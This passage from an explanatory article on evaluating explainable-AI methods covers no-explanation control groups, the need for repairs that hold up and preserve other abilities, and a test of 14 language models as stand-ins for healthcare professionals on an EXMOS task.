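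The last row helps show how much of the improvement came from the explanations. It represents developers who had the same time, data and computing power but no explanations, and who perhaps just cropped the edges of every image. In this example they did almost as well, so the explanations added about one percentage point. Kenny and colleagues likewise recommend including a group without explanations and measuring the model's performance after people have worked on it. Orgad and colleagues add that a repair should still work when researchers repeat it under different conditions and should leave the model's other abilities intact.

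Since such studies need many skilled participants, Kenny and colleagues tried using language models as stand-ins. They gave 14 models a version of the EXMOS task and checked whether the three kinds of explanation came out in the same order as with the healthcare professionals. Twelve models tended towards the same order, but the agreement was statistically significant for only five. Language models might therefore help researchers discard weak explanation methods before recruiting doctors.
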